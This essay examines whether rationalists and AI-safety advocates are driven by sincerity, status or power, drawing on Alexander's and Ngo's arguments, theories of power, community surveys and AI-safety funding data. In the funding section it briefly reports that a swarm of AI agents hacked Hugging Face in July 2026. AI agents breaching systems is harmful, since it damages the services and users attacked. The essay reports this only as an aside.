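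One test is whether people held their views before they could earn money from them. Nobody can have adopted an opinion in 2005 for a salary that nobody offered until 2020. The test is weaker for status, because status depends on the audience. Worrying about superhuman machines in 2005 would have made a person look odd at most universities and interesting on a transhumanist mailing list. An early member of a small group may even get more esteem from it than a latecomer gets from a large one. The test also covers only how someone came to a view, and a person who adopted it sincerely can later keep it for the approval it brings.

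Another test is what people give up. A sacrifice counts against a supposed motive only if the person gives up what that motive seeks, which critics and defenders both tend to forget. Giving away money is good evidence against greed, but sacrifice can also raise a person's status, as it long has for monks and hunger strikers. The evidence against a status motive is losing esteem among the people whose esteem the person wants. A rationalist might admit a serious mistake on LessWrong, defend a view the other users despise, or do dull work for which somebody else gets the credit. Brennan's impression that most rationalists adjust well when they find that saving the world involves paperwork is mild evidence of this kind.

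The best test of status-seeking is what people do when they don't expect others to know. Anonymous gifts, private memos and secret votes can't win public approval, but evidence of them is hard to collect and usually surfaces only through lawsuits, leaks and confessions.

*What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes recently rereading an old post on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and discovering that the author had "strong-downvoted" it at the time. LessWrong doesn't show who cast a vote, so this was not a bid for anyone's approval. The author thinks the reason was fear that the community would alienate OpenAI, and is horrified by how sycophantic this now looks. That motive is closer to caution about losing a powerful ally than to honest disagreement with the post or a desire for prestige, so neither side's favourite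 theory quite predicts it.

The author also admits joining OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power, and guesses that earlier recruits cared less about prestige. People rarely invent unflattering motives for themselves, so this is fairly strong evidence, though only about one person. The same essay describes alignment researchers as thinking about their impact on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, so someone can evidently believe that and still think ambition distorted much of their reasoning.

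The author also checks whether people acted on a belief when it was inconvenient. Researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by rewarding it, and that speeding up language models was therefore good for safety. People who found reinforcement learning frightening should have been reluctant to pioneer a version of it in which the rewards come from human ratings. But alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all enlarged their language models and then trained them this way. The author concludes that the safety argument was insincere. That may be too harsh, since a person could fear reinforcement learning in general and still think human ratings were a fairly safe use of it. But the author is right to look for something that a sincere believer would probably not have done.

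People's own accounts of their motives are unreliable in both directions. Ngo, the AI researcher who coined the term "structurally power-seeking", later wrote a short post about a job he had accepted too quickly. In it, he says that rationalists and effective altruists dislike thinking about how incentives and power skew their judgement, even though they think very clearly about other things. He had often discussed this problem in the abstract, but says he still failed to allow for it in his own case.

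### Alexander's reply to the cynics

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is probably the most widely read defence of the motives of people who warn about AI. Alexander wrote it in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of extinction more loudly than before and many commentators had decided that the warnings were a trick to raise the companies' value. He describes three versions of this accusation. In the first, the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work. In the second, they draw attention away from plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular, the companies want rules so strict that only a few well-connected firms could sell AI. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

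He begins with experts who don't work for the companies and are just as worried. He cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, and Bengio said he regretted his life's work. He then turns to employees who quit. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic.

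This is a very strong answer to the profit theory. People who own no shares in a company gain nothing when the shares go up, and people who give up their shares lose money by doing so. Alexander is slightly careless in listing Hinton among the experts with no tie to a big company, since Hinton had just left one, but by then he no longer had a salary to protect. The third winner of the prize, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and would have a financial reason to warn about AI if warnings were good for business, but he says he isn't worried.

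The argument is much weaker against a status motive. A scientist who leaves Google to warn humanity may become a hero to many people, and Kokotajlo gained a reputation for integrity that $2 million would not have bought him. Sincerity still seems a much likelier explanation for both, because there are easier ways to be admired. Bengio's regret is perhaps the strongest evidence of sincerity, since he was criticizing the work that had made him famous. The survey is also evidence against a status motive, because nobody is admired for ticking a box on a questionnaire. But most of the people who ticked it are not rationalists. Their answers show that a person can come to fear AI without gaining esteem, but not why a particular writer on LessWrong does.

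Alexander also argues that the heads of AI companies were worried about AI's dangers before they had companies. His main example is Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

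That year he also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented executives with a plan for a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. According to the *New Yorker* report that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

Amodei passes the test of having held his view before it was profitable, and in the Hedley episode he talked of cooperation in private, where it could not have impressed customers. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the theory that he invented the danger to sell a product. The theory that he sought status fits the evidence better. In 2013, a taste for long debates about superintelligence was an excellent way to be taken seriously by Yudkowsky's circle, though it was no help with the general public. By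 Alexander's account, OpenAI was also full of office politics, with Amodei leading one faction and Brockman the other, so proposals about safety were also bids for rank. None of this makes Amodei insincere. Alexander says he lost most of his fights with the company's president, and someone who wanted standing there had easier ways to get it.

Views from 2013 also can't settle what drives Amodei today. He now runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and money and attention can change how a person acts on a belief he still holds.

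The last argument is that the alleged plots "would be incredibly dumb". Telling customers that a product might kill them is an odd way to sell it, and a firm that asks governments for strict rules may get rules that hurt it. This counts against a deliberate scheme by competent executives, but not against a status motive, because people can seek esteem without a scheme and often do foolish things for it.

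Alexander's essay is about corporate profit, as its title indicates, so none of this is a fault in it. But for the same reason, it doesn't answer someone from SneerClub who thinks rationalists want to be admired.

### Ngo's argument that motive doesn't matter

In July 2024, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, criticised the AI-safety community without guessing at anyone's motives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". He said explicitly that this doesn't make its members selfish, or even wrong. But an outsider can't tell how far to trust people's stated reasons when ambition would so often lead to the same actions.

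He gives six examples. The community tries to raise a lot of money, to gain influence in governments and companies, and to control how AI systems get their values. When it hands out jobs and grants, it favours people who worry about AI. It tries to stop the release of some information, such as research and the numerical weights of trained models. It also tries to recruit students, some of them still at high school.

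Ngo admits that everybody who wants to get something done seeks power to some extent, but he thinks this community does so more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members tend to judge acts by their consequences, and anyone who reasons that way will notice that power is useful for almost any goal. They feel unusual urgency and responsibility because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also concentrate on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young, partly because the risks are abstract, and partly because of who founded it.

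Ngo's practical point is that the world defends itself against people who seem to be gathering power, whatever they say their reasons are. He lists five kinds of backlash that had already occurred:

- public criticism of companies that kept their models closed
- public criticism of billionaire philanthropy
- journalism that treats AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values the machines would have
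- the growth of an accelerationist movement, which wants faster progress and freely available AI

He expected the struggles to get rougher as AI became more important, because people who are extremely good at winning them would join in. He therefore advised the community to rely more on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also advised it to care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. He later added a warning against thinking it is your job to "ensure" that things go well, since other people can always spoil your plan and you will be tempted to control them.

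A more recent disagreement shows why it can be useful to leave motive out. Alexander opposes the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign at once and alert the world. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, build the dangerous system first, and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares this plan with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering version of the same ambition. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has seen Alexander as one of his heroes since he was a teenager, and he finds Alexander's plan wise and careful in tone. He still thinks both plans amount to the claim that we are the good guys and so we should get there first. People outside the winning company would have about as little say under either plan.

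### The replies to Ngo

On LessWrong, several readers were annoyed that Ngo, an OpenAI employee, was lecturing others about power. One wrote that his company was seeking more power than any group in history, and another that much of what he described was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining power. Ngo added a note about his employer. He replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power, so this is "priced in", and that companies' power-seeking helps explain why the public distrusts them.

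The objection is a good reason to check Ngo's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them, because OpenAI and the people who want to restrain it can both be grasping for power. The objection does matter when judging whether anyone has gone too far. A group that wants a law to stop a company from building a superhuman machine is seeking power over that company, but it would be odd to condemn this without asking who else would restrain the company.

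Another commenter asked how Ngo knew that the AI-safety community sought more power than the Sierra Club (an environmental group) or the Fabian Society (which set out to make Britain socialist). Ngo replied that he had compared it only with "most" advocacy groups, and that it was unfair to demand certainty. He also said he would now add rapid growth to his three reasons. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for AI safety or the Fabians. The comparison makes the community sound unusual, but it is the weakest part of Ngo's case.

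A third reader thought the label "power-seeking" was too broad. If Alice goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy, it seems silly to call her power-seeking. Ngo replied that one such act isn't enough, just as one grain of sand isn't a heap, but that the label would fit if Alice pitched herself to the most powerful person in every room. That is fair, but it means someone has to decide how much of this behavior counts as power-seeking.

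The longest dispute was over who belongs to the community. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that neither Lightcone nor MIRI was very power-seeking, and that neither shared a power base with the effective altruists who dominate AI safety in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy would not fund Lightcone. He also said that he thought most of what the wider movement did was harmful, and that he had urged people to reconsider their ties to it and had taken steps to get the EA community to shut down.

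Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian who insists he has nothing to do with the Baptists in his town. The two congregations visit each other's churches, share motives and often want the same laws, but the Episcopalian points to their theological quarrels and to the Baptists' main donor, who won't give to his church. Ngo thought that a power base is usually a set of overlapping factions, each seeking power for itself, and that their differences always look larger from inside. He proposed judging how separate the factions are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He judged that these factions fought far less fiercely with one another than with AI ethics researchers or accelerationists, and that they united over AI legislation and over persuading officials that the danger was real.

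Ngo agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organisations in the movement, but would not say the same of MIRI, which had become an advocacy group for policies that centralise power. Habryka agreed that a single power base had been a reasonable description a few years earlier. He thought much had changed since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading EA donor.

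Ngo's view seems more useful for judging how outsiders will react, since a senator's aide is unlikely to learn the difference between Lightcone and Open Philanthropy. Habryka's view is more useful for measuring power, because if one faction is trying to close another down, nobody controls their combined budget.

Ngo's predictions have done better than his advice. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, critics on Twitter accused AI-safety groups of running a paid influence campaign, much the backlash he had described. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of it because they want AI left unregulated. If so, the episode fits Ngo's theory less well. He described a society wary of anyone who gathers power, but rivals with money at stake would presumably have attacked the AI-safety groups however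 modest they had been. Johnston also grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that people should be suspicious of them too.

In LessWrong users' later review of the best posts of 2024, one reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its facts but argued that American politics turns any prominent issue into a fight between the parties, and that without electoral reform this would happen to AI safety however cooperative its advocates were. The reviewer reasoned that campaigners need public attention to pass laws and that attention brings polarisation, so Ngo's advice was "basically irrelevant" to what they should do. This is one reader's verdict, resting on a large claim about electoral systems, but it exposes a real gap, because Ngo never says how to inform the public without making the subject political.

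### Five ways to measure power

Sociologists and political scientists argued for much of the twentieth century about how to find out who has power, and they developed five main methods.

In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills studied power by looking at who held which positions. He argued that the people at the top of America's corporations, armed forces and federal government went to the same schools, moved between one another's jobs, and made the decisions that mattered. This method is the easiest to apply because job titles are public, and critics of the rationalists use it most. But a title only suggests what someone could do and doesn't show what they did. A safety researcher at an AI company may be able to delay a product, or may only be able to write a memo about it.

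To identify who held power in Atlanta, Floyd Hunter collected long lists of prominent people for *Community Power Structure* (1953) and had a panel of local judges choose the top forty, most of whom were businessmen. His critics objected that he had measured reputation rather than power. A group may be known for its influence because its enemies keep talking about it, and this is an obvious risk with the rationalist community, which has had a forum hostile to it for a decade.

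Robert Dahl thought that researchers should study actual decisions. In 1958 he argued that to test whether a ruling elite exists, researchers must define the group, find important decisions on which it disagreed with others, and check whether it regularly got its way. For *Who Governs?* (1961) he followed disputes in New Haven over party nominations, schools and the rebuilding of the city centre, and found that different people influenced each. Dahl's method is the strictest of the five. It also avoids the common mistake of crediting a group with every outcome it liked. For example, if a bill passes because trade unions and film stars wanted it, its passage is not evidence that a few rationalists who also wanted it have power.

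Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that Dahl had overlooked the power to keep a question off the agenda. The political scientist Matthew Crenson later gave an example from Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, with similar pollution, waited until 1962. Gary depended on US Steel, and Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to keep people from raising the issue, even though the company did very little. AI ethics researchers similarly complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software. It is hard to show that a topic missing from the agenda would otherwise have been on it.

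Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never think of resisting. This may be the form that best suits a movement that spreads its ideas through essays. It is also the hardest to establish, because a reader whom Yudkowsky has manipulated and one he has convinced with a good argument will both end up afraid of AI, though most people would say he had exercised power only over the first.

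Applied to the rationalist community, the five methods predict roughly the following.

| Measure | If the community has much power | If it has little |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (Mills) | Members hold posts that control budgets, rules or the release of models, and move between companies, government and foundations | Members hold junior or advisory posts, and their superiors overrule them |
| Reputation (Hunter) | Well-informed people with no stake in the quarrel name members as the ones who matter in AI | Mostly members and their critics name them |
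| Decisions (Dahl) | The community regularly gets its way against rich or well-organised opponents | It loses when opponents resist, and wins mainly when stronger groups want the same thing |
| Agenda (Bachrach and Baratz) | Officials and companies take up its questions and drop rival ones without a debate | Others choose the questions, and members must argue on their terms |
| Preferences (Lukes) | People want what it wants because its writings or institutions influenced them | Concern rises with the abilities of AI, and just as much among people who have never met its ideas |

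Whether researchers find an elite can depend on their method. In 1966 the sociologist John Walton compared several dozen studies of American towns and found that researchers who asked about reputations tended to find a small elite, while those who followed decisions tended to find scattered groups with limited influence. Similarly, critics of the rationalists list jobs and friendships and conclude that they are an elite, while defenders list defeats and conclude that they are just a group of bloggers. Both lists could be accurate, as long as the defenders count as members everyone the critics do.

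### Why seeking power is not having it

Five of Ngo's six examples begin with the word "trying". They are evidence of effort, but a community with no power could do all five, since it can try to raise money or influence a government and fail. The sixth is favouring people who worry about AI when giving out jobs and grants. Only a group with jobs and grants to give can do this, so if it happens on any scale, it is also evidence of power.

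A group's power can fall as its effort rises. If Ngo is right about backlash, each conspicuous attempt to gain influence creates opponents, so a community could work harder every year while its share of the influence over AI shrank. US Steel, by contrast, got its way in Gary for thirteen years without much effort.

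## Surveys: who the members are and how many there are

Judging whether rationalists hold more than their share of anything requires knowing who they are and how many there are. Most of the evidence comes from three regular surveys, which include only people who choose to answer.

The smallest survey is the LessWrong census, which a meetup organiser who writes as Screwtape runs each winter. The 2024 census drew 279 responses in 33 days, half as many as the year before and less than a tenth of the 3,083 in 2016. Screwtape ran another in December 2025, but LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, had listed no results from it by June 2026.

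Alexander's annual reader survey is much bigger, with 5,975 participants in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*. Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* asked readers for 20 to 30 minutes and offered free subscriptions to five of them, drawn at random. Every subscriber gets the invitation by email, so the sample probably includes many people who like Alexander but never visit LessWrong.

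The EA Survey had 2,078 respondents in 2024, down from 3,567 in 2022. Its analysts suspect that less involved people are less likely to answer, but they can't check, because nobody knows the movement's true composition. None of the three surveys has a proper response rate either, because nobody knows how many people could have answered.

### Compared with whom?

Effective altruists are mostly male, white, young and highly educated, which Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, say makes the movement "easy to caricature as an elitist and esoteric movement". To test that caricature, we need a comparison group. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) compares Alexander's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The table adds the other two surveys,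 and its last row counts only people with at least a bachelor's degree.

| | LessWrong users, 2024 | Alexander's readers, 2025 | Effective altruists, 2024 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32 | 38 | 32 | 50 |
| Male | 92% | 88% | 69% | 45% |
| White | 78% | 87% | 75% | 70% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 31% | 51% | – | 14% |
| Graduate or professional degree, among graduates | 45% | 58% | – | 40% |

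Half of Alexander's readers have a graduate or professional degree, about three and a half times the share of American adults. Most of that gap exists because many American adults never finished university. In the General Social Survey, 21.8% of adults had only a bachelor's degree and 14.3% had a further degree, so 40% of graduates had a further degree. Among graduates, the share is 58% for Alexander's readers and 45% for LessWrong users. By this measure LessWrong users look much like other American graduates, though they are younger and almost a fifth are still students.

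These comparisons are rough. Many respondents live outside the United States, and Screwtape warns that an AI wrote much of the analysis code and that readers should be "appropriately suspicious".

The universities people attended are better evidence of privilege. About 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, which teach a tiny fraction of the world's students. Oxford was the most common answer. The share is high partly because the movement recruited heavily at these universities, so these members may have been privileged before they joined.

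Rationalists stand out more for how many of them work in computing than for holding prestigious jobs. Some 58% of respondents to LessWrong's survey work or study in computing, including 15% in AI, whereas software engineers make up about 1.3% of the US population. The community is also more male than the software profession. Women are roughly a fifth of American software developers but 12% of Alexander's readers.

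Income would be the most useful figure, but the data on it are the worst. Screwtape tried to compare incomes with the General Social Survey but couldn't, because one of its income questions, designed for the 1970s, stops at $25,000, and another seemed to show nobody earning more than $200,000. The EA Survey has not included an income question since 2020. Its analysts describe the earlier incomes as surprisingly low, probably because so many respondents were students or had just started work, but they also think members come from strikingly well-off families. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, eight respondents were independently wealthy and 29 were unemployed. Members seem to have had a good start in life, but many have not yet become very successful.

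Few members share the politics of the Republican administration now in Washington, where a few Republican friends would probably give them more access than an Oxford degree. About 65% of Alexander's readers side with the Democrats and 10% with the Republicans, while American adults split 28% to 26%, with most of the rest independent. Among effective altruists, 70% lean left and 4.5% lean right. LessWrong has many more libertarians (28%) but hardly more conservatives (5%).

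Alexander's readers also disagree about AI. When asked about existential risk from AI, 43% said they were somewhat or extremely worried, and 35% said they were not very worried or not worried at all. The critics' argument depends on rationalists in important jobs acting alike, which can't be assumed if all of Alexander's readers count as rationalists.

### The intelligence scores

Rationalists have a reputation for reporting very high IQs, and the average reported in the 2024 census was 137, a score that about one person in 160 reaches. However, only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a number, and people who remember their IQ score are likely to have been pleased with it.

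A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to doubt the reported IQs. On an earlier survey, people who had taken well-known official tests reported about the same IQs as everyone else, so bad internet quizzes don't seem to be the whole problem. The commenter suspects that many scores date from childhood, when tests can give gifted children scores they would not get as adults. The commenter guesses that if all of Alexander's readers took a proper test, their average would be between 120 and 130. That would still make them a clever group, but about one person in 20 scores 125 or more, so many other people are as clever.

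A forum post on the size of the rationalist and EA communities compares them with Taylor Swift's fans. It assumes that the two communities have 10,000 members in the United States with an average IQ of 128, and that Swift has 6.6 million devoted American fans with an average of 100. With the usual spread of scores, about 4,500 of the rationalists and effective altruists would have an IQ above 130, compared with about 150,000 of the Swift fans. Any influence the rationalists have therefore can't come from a monopoly on intelligent people.

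### From a survey to a head count

One can estimate a group's size from a survey by dividing the number of members who responded by the share of the group that responded. The 2024 survey of Alexander's readers is a good one for this because it included a question about whether people identified with LessWrong. Of 5,981 respondents, 736 said they did and another 2,536 said "sort of".

The response rate has to be assumed. One estimate for staff of EA organisations is 40%, which is probably close to a ceiling for a long questionnaire about a blog. As a partial check, Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* reports that 48% of the people who took the LessWrong census had also taken Alexander's survey that year. The rate for LessWrong users in general is presumably lower, because people who fill in one questionnaire are more likely than most to fill in another. The estimates below use 10% as a low guess.

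| Who counts | Respondents | If 40% responded | If 10% responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who identify with LessWrong | 736 | 1,840 | 7,360 |
| The same, plus "sort of" | 3,272 | 8,180 | 32,720 |
| All readers who might take the survey | 5,981 | 14,950 | 59,810 |

Estimates of the community's size range from under 2,000 to about 60,000. The assumed response rate changes the estimate by a factor of four and the definition of a member changes it by a factor of eight, so agreeing on a definition would help more than better survey methods. The true range may be wider, since committed members are more likely to respond than casual readers. If only 2% of readers responded, there would be about 300,000 readers. The table also leaves out LessWrong users who don't read Alexander.

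The LessWrong census can't settle who counts as a member either. Fewer than half of the people who took it in 2024 said without qualification that they were members of the LessWrong community, and 65% had never been to a meetup. But 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which takes considerable commitment, and some of these readers may not consider themselves members.

The forum post with the Swift comparison uses several other clues to estimate that about 10,000 people are at least loosely rationalists or effective altruists. The writer doubles this to 20,000 to be generous. Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, gives a larger figure of "tens of thousands" for effective altruism alone, but he counts people who donate to recommended charities, many of whom have probably never read Yudkowsky.

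The subscriber counts of the relevant Reddit forums are among those clues. LessWrong's subreddit had 7,500 subscribers, effective altruism's had 27,000 and Slate Star Codex's had 64,000. SneerClub, which mocks LessWrong, had 19,000, more than twice as many as LessWrong's own subreddit and roughly equal to the post's generous estimate for both communities together. Comparing SneerClub with the other subreddits is fairer than comparing it with that estimate, because subscribing takes one click and some of its subscribers surely forgot about it. LessWrong's users also have their own website and little need for a subreddit. The Slate Star Codex number is inflated too, since for several years its subreddit hosted political arguments that attracted outsiders. Still, none of these is a mass movement, and all of their subreddits are small compared with one for people who hate cars, which had 443,000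 subscribers.

Defenders can fairly say that the community is small, but small groups can be powerful, as the twelve people who vote on American interest rates are. By the post's estimate, rationalists and effective altruists make up about 0.13% of US software engineers. They would have no influence if they were scattered at random across the industry, but a good deal if they were concentrated in a few AI companies. A head count can't show which is true. Data on members' degrees can't either, since a group can be well educated and well paid, as American dentists are, without anyone worrying that it is steering the country.

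Surveys also measure what members want more easily than how much influence they have. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the views of roughly 1,850 effective altruists, including how they would divide the movement's resources among broad kinds of cause. These responses don't show whether the people who hold the money agree.

### Who has heard of them

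Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and adjusted the results to match the population. Given a list of terms, about 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. So the researchers asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. They estimated that 1–2% of adults knew the term if the answers were judged generously, and fewer than 1% if they were judged strictly.

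The movement's institutions and thinkers were little better known. Open Philanthropy was familiar to 4% of adults, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation. About as many respondents said they were familiar with the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom as with a made-up person included in the survey.

Awareness seems to have been flat in the preceding months, since *Pulse 2024*, the first survey in the series, produced nearly the same estimates. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, which surveyed 6,130 people in April 2022, gave higher estimates of 6.7% by a generous standard and 2.6% by a strict one. Awareness is unlikely to have fallen after that, because FTX's collapse later that year put the movement in the news. The difference probably comes from how the researchers judged the answers.

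Figures for LessWrong are harder to find. It is probably no better known than effective altruism, which has drawn public attention through several popular books and a major fraud case involving one of its donors.

All of these surveys predate September 2026, when the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and other officials joined in. More Americans have presumably heard of the movement since then. In 2025, 65–70% of those who genuinely knew of it had a positive view and 20–28% had a negative one. Singer also says the movement has majority support among people who know its ideas. But these findings may not apply to people who learned the phrase from the Department of War, since they are not much like those who could explain effective altruism before it became a political insult.

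In judging the movement's power, who has heard of it matters more than how many have. One percent of American adults is about 2.7 million people, but that figure doesn't show whether they have any influence. Rethink Priorities found that awareness rose with income and education, was two to three times as high among men as among women, and was higher among people who had attended certain elite universities than among other university-educated people. So the movement is better known among people who tend to get influential jobs. The gap may not be large, since an earlier survey found that 7.9% of students at top universities had heard of effective altruism, hardly more than the generous 2022 estimate for all adults. These surveys sampled the public and students, and a sample of senators' aides or technology executives would be far more informative.

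### Looking for ambition in the questionnaires

None of the three surveys seems to include a direct question about whether people want status. Screwtape's plan for the 2025 census, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, allots 95 questions to sixteen sections, including five questions on intellect and fifteen on probabilities, but has no section on status or ambition. The closest study elsewhere is probably one from 2024 by the company AE Studio, described on the EA Forum. It covered the personality traits of about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, which are at best indirect evidence of why somebody writes about AI.

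A few questions in the 2024 LessWrong census touch on status-seeking, though they weren't designed to measure it. One asked respondents how much they would pay for five extra IQ points, and the median answer was $20,000. That fits SneerClub's complaint that rationalists prize intelligence, though someone might want to be smarter for many reasons besides status.

Respondents also estimated the chance that their own IQ was higher than that of most other respondents. The average estimate was 54%, close to the roughly 50% expected from a perfectly calibrated group. People convinced of their own superiority should have given higher numbers. Only 62 people answered, but this is a rare case in which rationalists ranked themselves against one another.

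Two other questions bear on Brennan's idea that the community promises its members that they will matter. Respondents were asked to name the most important problem in their field and then to say why they weren't working on it. About 45% said they were working on it, far more than Screwtape had expected. Some may be flattering themselves, but many named AI alignment and may in fact be working on it.

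## Funding records: who gives, who is refused and what that shows

Most of the community's organisations depend on a handful of donors. A grant or refusal alone doesn't prove how much power a rationalist group has, although critics tend to treat any grant as proof of power and defenders treat any refusal as proof of weakness. This is because a group can be close to a donor's money in three different ways.

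A group can receive a donor's money, which pays salaries and lets it do more but may also leave it unable to survive a quarrel with the donor. It can have private access to the donor, through a friendship, a referral or a hint about what the donor would like to fund. If people with access win grants that equally good applicants without it don't, the donor is playing favourites. The group can also decide where the donor's money goes, which is the closest of the three to power.

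Funding decisions give a foundation power over its grantees. Whether they also give it power over AI depends on what the grantees change. A list of grants can't show this, because a foundation could spend a billion dollars on reports that have no influence.

Groups are often open about their access to funders. Forethought, a research group, writes in its *2025 Fundraiser* that two large funders, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy, have endorsed it and are recommending it to other donors. A stranger with the same ideas would have to find those donors without that help. But the funders may also have endorsed Forethought because its work is good, and evidence about access usually cannot separate merit from connections.

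### Who pays for AI safety

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each major funder gives. It lists Open Philanthropy as Coefficient Giving, the name the organization took in November 2025.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $400M | 74% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
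| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 6% | $100M | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| Manifund and BlueDot | $6M | 1% | $10M | 1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | – | $250M | 14% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | – | $20M | 1% |
| Total | $541M | | $1,780M | |

Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Open Philanthropy's 2025 figure covers only the grants it publishes. The shares leave out two small funds that total about $13 million, but adding them would barely change the result.

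Economists measure a market's concentration by squaring each share and adding the results. One funder would score 1, and ten equal funders would score 0.1. For 2025 the sum is 0.74² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.01² ≈ 0.57. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.8 for 2025. On the 2026 estimates the score falls to 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equal funders.

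In a field like this, a group that Open Philanthropy refuses will struggle to replace the money. But the rationalists don't control the 74%, most of which comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and relies on Open Philanthropy to find and recommend grants, which the couple can still refuse.

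The totals are also small compared with the companies' money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, about 150 times the $541 million these funders gave to AI safety in 2025. One LessWrong commenter put a senior technical employee's pay at OpenAI at about $900,000 a year. At that rate, $541 million would pay about 600 such employees for a year. Philanthropists can't outbid the companies for many researchers, so any influence they have must come from paying for work the companies wouldn't do themselves.

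In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped to start, was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, told Smith that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, and a government might eventually have built something similar. Still, the grant seems to have produced expertise that a leading company wanted in an emergency, but OpenAI chose to ask for it, so the episode is better evidence that Redwood was useful than that it had power over OpenAI.

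### Jaan Tallinn's advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is where rationalists come closest to deciding where a large fortune goes. It distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In its 2025 round, twelve advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do if given to each applicant, and Tallinn chose how much weight to give each adviser. A computer program used these inputs to calculate the grants, which Tallinn could then adjust.

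The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve advisers. They include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist with a widely read blog about AI. The advisers recommended $34.33 million in total, well above the fund's forecast of $10–20 million. MIRI's share was $1,607,000, which looks bad because two of its leaders took part in the process.

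Soares and Bourgon sat in the main group of six advisers, which accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's money. The other $1,561,000 came from a separate group on "freedom", whose three members included Mowshowitz. One would expect this pattern if MIRI's leaders had stood aside from decisions about MIRI, though the totals can't prove that they did. About $1.39 million of MIRI's total was a promise to match other people's donations, so MIRI had to persuade other donors to give before it could collect that money. Lightcone got $1,311,000, almost all of it from the main group.

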